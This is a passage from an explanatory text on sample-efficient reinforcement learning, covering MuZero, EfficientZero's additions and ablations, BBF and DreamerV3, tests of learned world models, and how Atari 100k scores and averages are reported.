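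MuZero trains the three networks together on stretches of real play. It picks a stored moment t, computes s₀ from the observations up to that point, and applies g five times, using the five actions that the agent actually took next. It then compares its predictions with what happened:

l = Σ [ℓ_reward(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓ_value(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓ_policy(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0, …, 5.

Each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The targets are the real reward u, the value target z and the visit proportions π from the search the agent ran at that moment. An error in the fifth prediction changes all three networks, because they all contributed to that prediction.

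In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the next ten rewards, with discounting, and then adds the search's own estimate of what will follow. Suppose the agent will win a point in Pong three steps from now and get no other reward in the next ten steps, and the search values the position after those ten steps at 0.2. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the target is

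0.997² × 1 + 0.997¹⁰ × 0.2 ≈ 1.19.

MuZero's hidden state only has to carry enough information to predict reward, value and policy, because the loss doesn't compare predicted screens with real ones. In Atari, MuZero compresses the last 32 screens and actions into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, and it may be impossible to reconstruct a picture from this grid. The model can ignore a change in background colour that doesn't affect the score. SimPLe, by contrast, had to generate its imagined screens.

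Omitting information probably makes it harder for MuZero to adapt when rewards change, because training on one set of rewards does not require a model to keep information that would matter only under another. If a game's designers started awarding points for an object that had been decoration, MuZero's hidden state might not represent that object, and the agent would need new experience to learn about it.

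### Playing while learning

MuZero plays the real game throughout training and never switches from learning the rules to using them, although popular accounts sometimes say that it first learns the rules and then practises in its imagination. Its model is random at first, so its look-ahead is useless, but it still has to choose actions, and the real game supplies the observations and rewards that improve the model. A recent copy of the network keeps playing and sending new data while the training program updates the weights.

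The rewards that MuZero trains on are also real, although the search that produces its policy targets takes place in the learned model. MuZero still gets some help from the rules. In board games, the environment provides the legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. Inside the search, however, MuZero has to predict what will happen, and the search can continue past the end of a game because the learned model has no rule for when a game ends.

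MuZero plans with a learned model in Atari games, but it doesn't play against itself there as it does in chess, shogi and Go. The Atari games it learned have a single agent, and in Pong the console controls the other paddle. That opponent doesn't improve as MuZero does, so MuZero doesn't face increasingly strong opponents, and a game's difficulty depends on its design. MuZero's Atari training is still commonly described as self-play, which is understandable because Schrittwieser and colleagues label the chips that generated their Atari data as being for "selfplay".

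MuZero plays Atari games without an opponent, so its Atari scores are not evidence for self-play. Chess results can show that a system needs no human examples when it can play against a copy of itself. Most real tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, have no opponent, so the Atari results are more relevant to them.

### What the learned model achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Atari, its creators tested two settings, neither of which was close to two hours of play:

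| Setting | Frames per game | Time at normal speed | Median human-normalized score, 57 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | about 10.5 years | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 38.6 days | 731% |

The second version was more sample-efficient, partly because it searched old positions again with its latest network to get fresh training targets. With the same 200 million frames, the model-free agent Rainbow had a median score of 231%.

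In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards, MuZero scored 0 even after 20 billion frames, while the reference human scored 4,753. Planning helps an agent reach rewards that its model predicts, but the model cannot learn to predict rewards if the agent never finds one.

The researchers also tested how much the learned model contributed. In Go, searching with it worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when MuZero searched for about a hundred times longer than in training. This is a strong result because small prediction errors could easily have piled up over a long search. In Atari, searching during play brought only a small benefit. Scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per decision, and the agent played well even when it took the policy network's choice with no look-ahead.

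Search seems to have helped MuZero learn. When the researchers replaced its training method with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and kept the network size and amount of training the same, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that search gives the network better training targets. The comparison covers only one game, and it changed both the training objective and the use of search, so it can't separate their effects.

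### Play that self-play never covered

A self-play program practices mostly against an opponent that makes the same kinds of moves it does, so it can become extremely strong and still play badly in positions that such games rarely reach.

Kong and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, for which a solver can find the best moves in any position. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5% of the program's moves were among the best available, but no game was free of mistakes. In 56 positions reached through random moves, the figure dropped to 59%. This is what one would expect if the program plays worse in positions unlike those it met in self-play, though 56 positions is a small sample and a program with more training might do better. Some of the mistakes would not have changed the result, because the solver counts a slow win as worse than a fast one. When the researchers added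 the solver's best moves to the training targets, the figures rose to 85% in self-play and 77% in the random positions, so a shortage of good training signals probably explains part of the problem.

Researchers found a more surprising weakness in KataGo, which normally beats the best human players easily. They trained other programs solely to defeat it, and these won regularly by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged. The attacking programs were otherwise poor players, and Scientific American reports that human amateurs could beat them. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that a strong amateur who learned to exploit the weakness won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer help during play.

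Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness. They tested programs trained on positions showing the problem, programs trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and programs with a different network architecture. Some of these defences worked against known attackers, but none withstood new attackers trained with a fraction of the computation used for the defended programs. Because changing the architecture did not help, the researchers regard self-play itself as a likely cause. A program may explore too little when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way. They did not test this explanation directly.

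The attackers could query KataGo's network and play many games against a frozen copy of it. No human champion has faced an opponent who could practise against an unchanging copy of them, and such an opponent might well find blind spots in a person too. The attacks therefore don't show that KataGo lacks a real understanding of Go, or that people have no such weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues note that once the weakness is known, people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the main kind of attack. KataGo's developers added positions involving this attack to its training data for over a year, and new variants still beat it. A beginner learns this one concept from far fewer examples than a superhuman program does, which supports Chollet's objection to judging intelligence by skill.

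## Systems that learn Atari games in two hours of play

The more sample-efficient version of MuZero needed 38.6 days of play per Atari game. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) cut this to two hours by making three additions to the algorithm. On the 26 games of Atari 100k, their agent, EfficientZero, had a mean human-normalized score of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%, and it beat the reference human in 14 games. No earlier agent had passed 100% on both measures with so little play. These figures are from the conference proceedings, and another edition of the paper gives 194.3% and 109.0%. Other agents have reached similar scores with quite different methods, and comparing them helps show what reduced the amount of play needed.

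### Reanalysis

MuZero stores its games and trains on them repeatedly. Most of each record stays true: the screens, the actions the agent took and the rewards it received. The policy target goes out of date, because it records which actions a search favoured with the network the agent had at the time. Early in training that network was close to random. *Reanalysis* replaces the outdated part:

1. The training program picks a stored moment and computes its hidden state with a recent copy of the network.
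2. It runs a new search from that state inside the learned model.
3. It uses the new visit proportions as the policy target, and the new search's estimates in the value target.
4. It trains the network on these targets.

None of this uses up samples. A chess player who goes back over old games with better judgement does something similar.

EfficientZero relies heavily on reanalysis, recomputing the policy target for 99% of its training examples and the value target for all of them. Ye and colleagues list 220,000 training updates with 256 examples in each, or about 56 million examples from 100,000 real steps. On average, each real step serves as the starting point of an example about 560 times, whereas the retuned Rainbow replayed 32 transitions per real step.

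With reanalysis alone, Ye and colleagues' own version of MuZero reached a median score of only 22.7% after training on two hours of play. They traced the low score to three problems and made an addition to the algorithm for each.

### Matching predicted states to real ones

MuZero trains its model only to predict reward, value and policy. Rewards in Pong are too rare to provide much information about how the ball moves, and the value and policy targets are estimates that are inaccurate early in training.

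EfficientZero adds feedback after every step. The dynamics network predicts the next hidden state, ŝ, and the representation network computes the hidden state s′ from the actual next screen. Training brings ŝ closer to s′. The hidden state is a 6 × 6 grid with 64 numbers in each cell, so each step of play provides 2,304 numbers to learn from besides the reward.

The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity between the two states, after small extra networks have transformed them:

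ℓ_sim = −cos(s′, ŝ).

The result is −1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a hidden state had only two numbers, a real state of (0.6, 0.8) and a prediction of (0.8, 0.6) would give −0.96. Training holds s′ fixed and adjusts only the prediction, since the state computed from a real screen is probably more accurate. Holding s′ fixed also makes the network less likely to give every screen the same hidden state, which would make every prediction perfect but useless.

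Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the extra loss by training a separate network to reconstruct screens from hidden states. The network could reconstruct the current screen from the current hidden state with or without the loss, but it could reconstruct later screens from predicted states only with the loss. Without it, predicted states had evidently drifted away from the kind of state that real screens produce, which matters because the agent's search consists almost entirely of predicted states.

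The new loss trains the model to predict everything the representation network encodes, whether or not it is relevant to reward. This is in tension with one of MuZero's supposed strengths, that its model could ignore whatever had no bearing on reward. The primer *EfficientZero* calls it puzzling that the loss helps so much, because the network could easily waste capacity on useless detail. With only two hours of play, a shortage of feedback may hurt performance more than wasted capacity does.

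### Predicting a sum of rewards

MuZero predicts the reward at each future step separately, so it has to get the timing right. Suppose the agent is about to miss the ball in Pong. The model predicts rewards of 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 for the next five steps, but the real rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. Two of the five predictions are wrong, even though the model correctly predicted that the agent would lose the point.

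The search hardly needs the exact timing. It evaluates a line of play by adding up the rewards along it and then adding the value of the last state:

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₖ.

EfficientZero directly predicts the sum of the reward terms, which Ye and colleagues call the *value prefix*. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, takes the predicted states in order and outputs the total so far. After five steps it starts again from zero.

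The comparison of the two methods used a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps from a half-trained agent. The network that predicted single rewards fitted its training data better, but its predictions five steps ahead had much larger errors on unseen data, apparently because it had memorized the timing of particular rewards.

Without the value prefix, the system's score falls only from 117% to 106% of the human score in Pong, but from 115% to 47% in Q*bert. These results don't support the researchers' claim that the value prefix matters most in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and less where rewards are frequent, as in Q*bert.

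### Shorter reward chains for older play

The third problem is the value target, which MuZero computes from a series of actual rewards and an estimate of what follows them. Those rewards depend on how the agent played when it collected them. If an early, weaker version missed the ball, the stored reward of −1 lowers the target for the position before the miss, even if the current agent would return the ball easily. Researchers call this an *off-policy* problem. Projects with billions of frames can largely ignore it because most of their data are recent, but an agent with two hours of play has to keep using its oldest experience.

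EfficientZero shortens the chain as the data age, then searches again with the current network from the point where the chain stops:

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ₋₁ + γˡν.

Here the u's are stored rewards, l is the length of the chain, and ν is the value that the new search gives to the position l steps later. With the settings that Ye and colleagues chose, the chain loses one reward for every 60,000 updates since the agent collected the data:

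| Age of the stored play, in updates | Real rewards in the chain |
|---|---|
| Under 60,000 | 5 |
| 60,000 to 119,999 | 4 |
| 120,000 to 179,999 | 3 |
| 180,000 or more | 2 |

In a hypothetical example, the agent lost the point on the third step of an old Pong rally, and the value after the lost point is 0. With EfficientZero's discount factor of about 0.988 per step, a value target that uses five recorded rewards is about −0.98. A target that uses only two stops just before the miss and adds the discounted value from a new search. If that search predicts that the current agent will return the ball and values the position at 0.3, the target is about 0.29.

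In one game, Up N Down, Ye and colleagues compared these targets with values they estimated from the finished agent's play. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for data from early in training, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for data from the end. Even with the correction, old data remained less reliable than new data. The correction also doubled the computation needed for reanalysis.

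### The complete loss

EfficientZero minimizes the following quantity, averaged over five predicted steps:

L = ℓ(U, R) + λ₁ℓ(π, p) + λ₂ℓ(z, v) + λ₃ℓ_sim + c‖θ‖².

The policy term ℓ(π, p) and the penalty on large weights, c‖θ‖², work as they do in MuZero. The other three terms are new or altered:

- ℓ(U, R) is the gap between the real sum of rewards U and the predicted sum R.
- ℓ(z, v) is the gap between the corrected value target and the predicted value.
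- ℓ_sim is small when the predicted hidden state resembles the real one.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.25 and 2. The consistency term has the largest weight, but the terms are on different scales, so the weights alone don't show which has the most influence.

### What each addition contributes

Ye and colleagues removed one addition at a time and retrained the agent on all 26 games. The last column below gives the number of games in which each version beat the reference human, calculated from the scores for individual games.

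| Version | Median | Mean | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.16 | 1.90 | 14 |
| Without matching of hidden states | 0.34 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Without the value prefix | 0.55 | 1.48 | 10 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 0.84 | 1.48 | 12 |
| MuZero with reanalysis | 0.23 | 0.56 | 5 |

(The primer gives 0.86 for the median without the off-policy correction, but the paper's own table has 0.836.)

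Matching hidden states clearly matters most in every column, but the sizes of the other drops are less reliable. EfficientZero scored 74% in Freeway and 115% in Q*bert, with no game in between. If two of its 14 wins had fallen below Freeway, the median would have dropped from 116% to 74% or lower. Removing the value prefix reduced the number of wins by four, and removing the correction reduced it by two, so changes in a few games produced large drops in the median.

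The table also doesn't show how much of the gain came from each addition. The three drops in the median add up to 1.75, almost twice the full gain of 0.93 over MuZero. The additions depend on one another. For example, a more accurate model also makes the new searches in the value target more accurate.

Smaller tests on eight games helped isolate the causes of two of the effects. EfficientZero randomly shifts its training images by a few pixels, a common way to get more out of limited data, but scores were similar on the whole without these shifts. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the matching itself. Within the off-policy correction, shortening the reward chain mattered more than the new search. In Q*bert, keeping the chain at a fixed length lowered the score from 15,269 to 7,945, while removing the new search's value lowered it only to 14,738.

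The Atari tables give average scores over 32 evaluation games but not the spread between independent training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. In Boxing and Crazy Climber, the agent did better without the value prefix.

Ye and colleagues also tested EfficientZero on three simulated control tasks with the same limit of 100,000 steps. It scored 813 on a task that requires swinging up and balancing a pole, compared with 218.5 for MuZero, and it also scored far higher than MuZero on the other two. These results make it less likely that EfficientZero's additions only help on Atari.

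### What two hours of play cost in computation

EfficientZero takes about 7 hours to learn one game on 4 GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours, so training lasts about 3.5 times as long as the two hours of play it learns from. Most of the computation goes into reanalysis. This is still far less compute than MuZero's largest Atari runs used, which Ye and colleagues put at 64 TPUs for 12 hours per game. Part of the saving came from a smaller dynamics network, with 1 block of layers instead of MuZero's 16. The researchers found that two hours of data did not require a larger one.

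Agents with the same sample budget can require very different amounts of computation. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained several such agents on a single consumer GPU. DreamerV3 took about 4 hours per game, while DIAMOND, whose model generates full images, took about 6 days.

### Gains without planning

EfficientZero combines a learned model, a tree search and extensive repeated training on the same data. Repeated training also helps agents that have neither a model nor a search. A retuned version of Rainbow, a model-free agent, roughly matched the model-based SimPLe, and its gain came mainly from training more on each sample.

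SPR ("self-predictive representations"), the best agent on Atari 100k before EfficientZero, starts from Rainbow. It adds small random changes to the training images and a loss that trains the network to predict its own later hidden states. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that EfficientZero's matching loss closely resembles SPR's. But SPR uses the prediction only to improve how the network represents the screen. When it acts, it picks the action with the highest estimated value without looking further ahead. SPR's median was 41.5%, against 26.8% for the best earlier method in Ye and colleagues' table, which suggests that richer feedback per sample contributed to the gains.

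BBF is the most direct test of whether planning with a learned model is necessary. It uses no tree search or imagined games, yet Feigenbaum and colleagues report that it reached superhuman performance on Atari 100k. It relies mainly on a much larger network, SPR's prediction loss, and up to eight training updates per real step, compared with DQN's one update every four steps.

Training a large network this much on so little data normally makes it overfit, meaning it memorizes the games it has seen and copes badly with new ones. BBF counters this partly by resetting some of its network's weights at intervals. It keeps its stored games after each reset, so it can relearn quickly from all its experience, including what it collected after its early mistakes. It also penalizes large weights and varies the length of its reward chains. BBF needs these measures, because enlarging the network without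 them made the agent worse in the original experiments. The wider variant that Feigenbaum and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since it scored worse than plain BBF.

BBF therefore shows that an agent can learn Atari games in two hours of play without planning with a learned model. BBF does learn to predict what follows from its actions, because its training includes SPR's loss, but it does not use those predictions to choose actions. Learning to predict may be what matters, with planning as one of several ways to benefit from it.

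Ye and colleagues never removed the search in their ablations, so the ablations can't show whether it was necessary. Their MuZero baseline shows only that search and reanalysis are not sufficient, since it had both and scored below SPR.

### Planning and practising with a learned model

DreamerV3 instead uses its model to generate extra practice. It learns to compress each screen into a hidden state and to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the game will continue. Unlike MuZero, it also learns to reconstruct the screen. It then plays onward inside the model from states in its stored games and improves its policy on these imagined sequences. In the real game, it acts on the policy directly, without a search. If agents of this kind do well, that suggests a model helps by supplying extra practice as well as by letting an agent look ahead.

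EfficientZero V2 (2024) extends EfficientZero's search to tasks with too many actions to list. The original agent handled control tasks by dividing each joint's range of movement into five settings. That works for one or two joints, but a robot arm with seven would have 5⁷, or 78,125, possible actions at every step. V2 samples a small number of promising actions and searches only among those. This removes a practical barrier to using the method on robots, but it does little to explain why EfficientZero needed so few samples on Atari, where there are at most 18 actions.

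The agents differ in three respects that the label "model-based" tends to blur:

| Agent | Learns to match later hidden states | Searches before acting | Trains its policy on imagined play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned Rainbow | No | No | No |
| SPR | Yes | No | No |
| BBF | Yes | No | No |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Through search targets |
| EfficientZero | Yes | Yes | Through search targets |

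All the agents that reached human-level scores on two hours of play learn in some way to predict later hidden states, and they train many times on each sample. They differ in whether they use search and imagined play. Heavy reuse of data with richer feedback is therefore a more likely common cause of the gains than planning, though nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a single agent.

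### How good are the learned models?

Lu and colleagues tested whether agents that learn from imagined play contain a working copy of the game. They retrained five such agents on Pong: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. Each alternates between collecting real play, updating a model of the game and training a policy inside that model. After retraining, the researchers froze each model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it by the agent's usual method, and had the new policy play real Pong. If the model were a good copy of the game, the new policy should have played about as well as the original.

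| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

A score of −21 in Pong means losing every point. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken too long. The new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

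The researchers also looked at what the frozen models generated when an unrelated Pong program chose the actions. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and in STORM's model the paddle did not respond properly to commands. Each model's sequences looked fine when its original policy chose the actions.

Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model helps locally, by generating useful variations on the situations the current policy gets into, while fresh data from the real game keep correcting the model as the policy changes. If an untrained policy learns in a frozen model, it reaches situations where the model is wrong, and no new data correct the errors. The policy can also learn to exploit these errors by finding moves that score in the model but fail in the real game.

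They tested this explanation by freezing the models during or at the end of normal training while the original policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 ended at −19 or worse in every case, compared with 1.0 when its model kept updating. DIAMOND lost up to 9 points. But Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model, and STORM's results varied with no clear pattern. Constant correction seems to explain only part of the weakness.

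Another part may come from which details the models learn to reproduce. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so a model trained to reproduce whole screens is penalized little for getting it wrong. When the researchers gave errors around the ball extra weight, new policies trained on the generated images improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but all of them still lost to the console on average.

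The study used one training run per agent, so individual results could change with more runs, but a drop across this many games and four different designs is unlikely to be due to chance. It did not include MuZero or EfficientZero, whose models might do better, since MuZero's loss concentrates on what affects the score, or worse, since a new policy would need good predictions in positions the old policy had stopped visiting. For the agents Lu and colleagues tested, a high score after two hours of play is not evidence that the agent has learned how the game works in general.

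### Whether imagined experience counts

A system that plays a game for two hours can get far more than two hours of practice. Soon after EfficientZero appeared, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined someone who learns the rules of chess from 15 minutes of play against a computer, then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against themselves in their head. By the usual way of counting, this person became good at chess after 15 minutes. Byrnes accepts that this count is useful where real experience is hard to collect, as in robotics, but he argues that comparisons between machines and brains should use the total number of games, real and imagined.

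The independent researcher Gwern Branwen replied that real samples are the scarce resource, so if a machine can make up for a lack of them through imagined practice better than people can, that is an advantage for the machine and no reason to discount its result. He also pointed out that these agents alternate between real and imagined play, so a surprise in the real game can correct all the imagined play that follows. Lu and colleagues' later results support this second point. The models they froze did not quite match the real game, so more imagined play would have meant more practice at a slightly different game.

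Estimates from the agents' settings show that EfficientZero's saving over DQN is much smaller when counted in replayed transitions than in real steps. DQN used 50 million real steps per game, 500 times as many as EfficientZero, for a similar median score on these 26 games. But DQN trained on about 400 million replayed transitions, while EfficientZero trained on 56 million examples of five steps each, or about 280 million transitions, which is only about 30% fewer.

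EfficientZero also searched inside its learned model. If each reanalyzed example involved only one search of 50 simulations, the searches took about 2.8 billion simulated steps, equivalent to nearly six years at the speed of the real game. These steps form short branches from stored positions rather than complete games, so they aren't directly comparable to six years of practice. But if they are counted as experience, EfficientZero used more than DQN.

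No one can count a person's imagined practice in the same way. A person may rehearse a game while daydreaming or asleep, and the brain is known to replay recent experience without deliberate effort, so the human total could be much larger than the hours spent playing. Byrnes has since argued that this affects the comparison less than it seems, because a person absorbed in imagination is mostly not taking in anything new. On this view, imagined practice replaces some of a person's real experience, whereas a computer can fit thousands of imagined steps between two real ones.

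Gwern's count measures how much contact with the world a system needs before it becomes competent. That is what matters to someone who wants a robot to learn the layout of a kitchen, and to anyone who doubted that deep learning could ever manage with little data. The count also fits Chollet's formula, in which experience means information that is new to the system, because imagined play contains only what the agent has already extracted from real play. Byrnes's count bears on whether the machine learns as much from each piece of practice as a brain does. EfficientZero's two hours are no evidence that it does, since the agent may be making up for weaker learning by rehearsing more than any person could.

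## What the Atari score tables and trend studies show

The claim that machines can learn Atari games in two hours rests mostly on one benchmark, Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with SimPLe in 2019. The best scores on it rose steeply until 2021 and have risen slowly since. Dorner's trend study covers an earlier period and more than twice as many games. The benchmark scores and the trend study both show real progress, but the amount depends on which games researchers include and how they combine the results.

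### The Atari 100k protocol

Researchers train a new agent on one Atari game for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. They then stop training and measure the agent's average score over more plays of the same game. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 100 plays in *Mixture-of-World Models*. Evaluation plays don't count toward the 100,000 steps because the agent doesn't learn from them. Researchers repeat the whole procedure a few times with different random starting weights, then do the same for each of the other 25 games.

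Each result becomes a human-normalized score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reference human could become familiar with each game under the same sample limit.

Researchers then reduce the 26 scores to a mean, a median or an *interquartile mean* (IQM). To compute the IQM, they pool all the runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and average the rest. With 26 games and five runs of each, about 65 of the 130 scores remain.

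### Leading scores since 2019

Most of the figures below come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 12 agents. The figures for the two versions of EfficientZero come from Zhang and colleagues' table, and those for SPR and NASDAQ come from *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). NASDAQ is a model-free agent that also learns to predict the next screen. IRIS, like DreamerV3, trains its policy on imagined play.

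| Year | Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Retuned Rainbow | 35.0% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 2 |
| 2020 | SPR | 65% | 42% | 43% | – |
| 2021 | EfficientZero | 194.5% | 109.0% | – | 14 |
| 2022 | IRIS | 104.6% | 28.9% | 50.1% | 9 |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | 112.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 9 |
| 2023 | STORM | 126.6% | 58.0% | 63.6% | 10 |
| 2023 | BBF | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% | 12 |
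| 2024 | DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 11 |
| 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 242.8% | 128.6% | – | 15 |
| 2026 | NASDAQ | 93% | 34% | 42% | – |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues' agent | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% | 14 |

By these measures, progress has slowed sharply. The best median rose almost sixfold in the two years to 2021 but by less than a fifth in the three years to 2024, and none of the 2026 agents in the table has beaten the 2024 figure. The best IQM rose from 104.5% in 2023 to 107.0% in 2026. Chen and colleagues report that their agent has the highest median and IQM of those they compare, but they leave out both versions of EfficientZero. The original EfficientZero, which is five years older than their agent, has a slightly higher median and outscores the human in as many games.

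Small differences between rows mean little, because the same agent can score quite differently in different papers. When Zhang and colleagues reran STORM with its official code and settings, its mean fell from 126.7% to 114.3%, its median from 58.4% to 42.5%, and its score in Private Eye from 7,781 to 100. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 125% for DreamerV3, while Chen and colleagues report 112.0%. Feigenbaum and colleagues measured an IQM of 84% for BBF instead of 104.5%, because they were limited to two training updates per step and BBF does best with eight.

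The figures for EfficientZero V2 are also slightly inconsistent. The 26 individual scores in Zhang and colleagues' table give a mean of about 270% and a median of about 123%, so some of the printed numbers are probably wrong. The gain in the median since 2021 could therefore be even smaller than the table shows. Discrepancies of this size are far too small to explain the sixfold rise before 2021.

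### Possible reasons for the slowdown

Training more on each sample was one way to raise low-data scores, but it seems to have limits. Chen and colleagues varied the number of updates per step from one to eight in four games. In Alien and Amidar, their agent did better with four updates than with fewer, but eight made it worse in some games. In Breakout it did better with few updates, and Bank Heist was the only game where it kept improving up to eight. Chen and colleagues suspect that heavy reuse of data lets a few of the network's weights grow far larger than the rest, so the network adapts less easily to new data.

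Researchers also have other goals. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that works across 87 environments, many of them simulated control tasks, without much computation. Their method, NASDAQ, scores below DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, but the DreamerV3 network in that comparison is about 40 times as large, which a table of Atari scores doesn't take into account.

It also doesn't measure how early within the budget an agent reaches a given score. Scores are clearly improving more slowly, but these tables don't show how much progress in sample efficiency itself has slowed.

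Scores kept rising on at least one harder game, Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive, with 22 achievements to unlock. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports a score of 58.1% for its agent EMERALD after 10 million steps. Human experts scored 50.5%, the best earlier agent in the comparison 42.5%, and the largest version of DreamerV3 39.6%. EMERALD was the first agent to pass the experts within 10 million steps, but that is 100 times as many as Atari 100k allows. It found diamonds in only 0.5% of its games, while the experts found them in 12%.

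### What the averages hide

EfficientZero V2 has a mean of more than twice the human score, yet it beats the human in only 15 of the 26 games. In eight of the other 11, the human also beats every other agent in Zhang and colleagues' table:

| Game | Human | Best agent score | Agent | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 24,460 | BBF | 63% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 2,385 | BBF | 54% |
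| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,673 | STORM, as published | 36% |
| Hero | 30,826 | 11,434 | STORM, rerun | 35% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | EfficientZero V2 | 19% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 245 | BBF | 14% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 7,781 | STORM, as published | 11% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | EfficientZero V2 | 5% |

In most of these games, agents fall far short of the human score. In six of the 26 games, no agent gets halfway from random play to the human score, although the best agents average over 200% across all the games. In Private Eye, no agent scored more than 100 points, apart from the one STORM result that did not hold up when rerun.

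The mean hides these failures because agents can score far above the human in a few games. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that agents master easily. Those three account for about 45% of BBF's total, and without them its mean would fall from 225% to about 140%. The human scored only 12 points in Boxing, so an agent that improved from 12 to 24 there would raise the 26-game mean as much as one that went from random play to human level in Seaquest, a gain of almost 42,000 points.

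The median avoids this problem but is almost unaffected by the worst results. The median of 26 scores is the average of the 13th and 14th lowest, and EfficientZero V2 beat the human in both of those games. Its median would therefore be the same if it had played no better than at random in all 11 games it lost.

The IQM shares this weakness, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. In BBF's results that quarter consists mostly of Private Eye, Seaquest, Alien, Amidar, Hero and Ms. Pac-Man. An agent could double its score in Seaquest and leave its IQM unchanged. The IQM is reasonable for comparing two training methods, since a robust average is less easily distorted by one lucky game, but it is a poor basis for saying that agents have reached human level, because it leaves out most of the games that people still win easily.

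The number of games in which an agent beats the human score is a cruder measure but harder to inflate. It has risen from 14 to 15 since 2021. Agents also fail in different games. BBF beats the human in Chopper Command and Kangaroo, where EfficientZero V2 does not, and IRIS does so in Freeway, where EfficientZero V2 scores 0. In 18 of the 26 games, at least one agent in the table beats the human, but no single agent does so in more than 15.

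### Missing games and small numbers of runs

The 26 games are a selection that Feigenbaum and colleagues describe as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. It leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, in which MuZero scored nothing after 20 billion frames. Excluding such games from a two-hour test makes sense, because hardly any agent would find the first reward in so little play. Nearly all would score about zero, so the game would not help researchers choose between them.

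The selection still makes comparisons with people too favourable to the agents. A score of 100% on Atari 100k means human level on games chosen partly because agents can make progress in them. Several of the selected games are also difficult to explore. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classes Seaquest as one of these and contrasts it with Pong, where quick reactions are enough.

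Even a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle new levels, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, agents are trained and tested on the same game layouts. They therefore also tried their agent on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically. After 25 million steps on 200 training levels, its mean score on unseen levels, normalized for each game, was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO, an older method. The gain was clearest in games with frequent rewards, and mazes remained hard.

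Luck also affects scores, because training is partly random and five runs of one agent on one game can end far apart. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues warned that researchers who compare averages from a handful of runs can mistake luck for progress, and they recommended reporting the IQM with a range of uncertainty. Feigenbaum and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing new sets of runs at random from the ones they have, recomputing the IQM each time, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. Their ensemble of five BBF networks had an IQM of 96%, compared with 84% for a single BBF, but it did better in only 15 of the 26 games. Researchers quote many medians without an uncertainty range.

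### One network for many games

Most entries in the score tables come from 26 networks, each trained separately on one game, whereas the same person can play all 26. Two recent projects trained a single network on all the games at once.

Pu and colleagues first trained a single copy of UniZero, an agent descended from MuZero, on eight games. It learned Pong quickly, but in Seaquest and Chopper Command it improved for a while and then collapsed as a growing share of its artificial neurons stopped responding to any input. The researchers attribute the collapse to competition between games, in which corrections that help with an easy game can change the shared weights in ways that hurt a harder one. To reduce this interference, they built ScaleZero, which divides parts of the network into "experts" and sends each input to only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to STORM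 to create Mixture-of-World Models, or MoW.

| Agent | Networks for 26 games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero | 26 | 38% | 21% |
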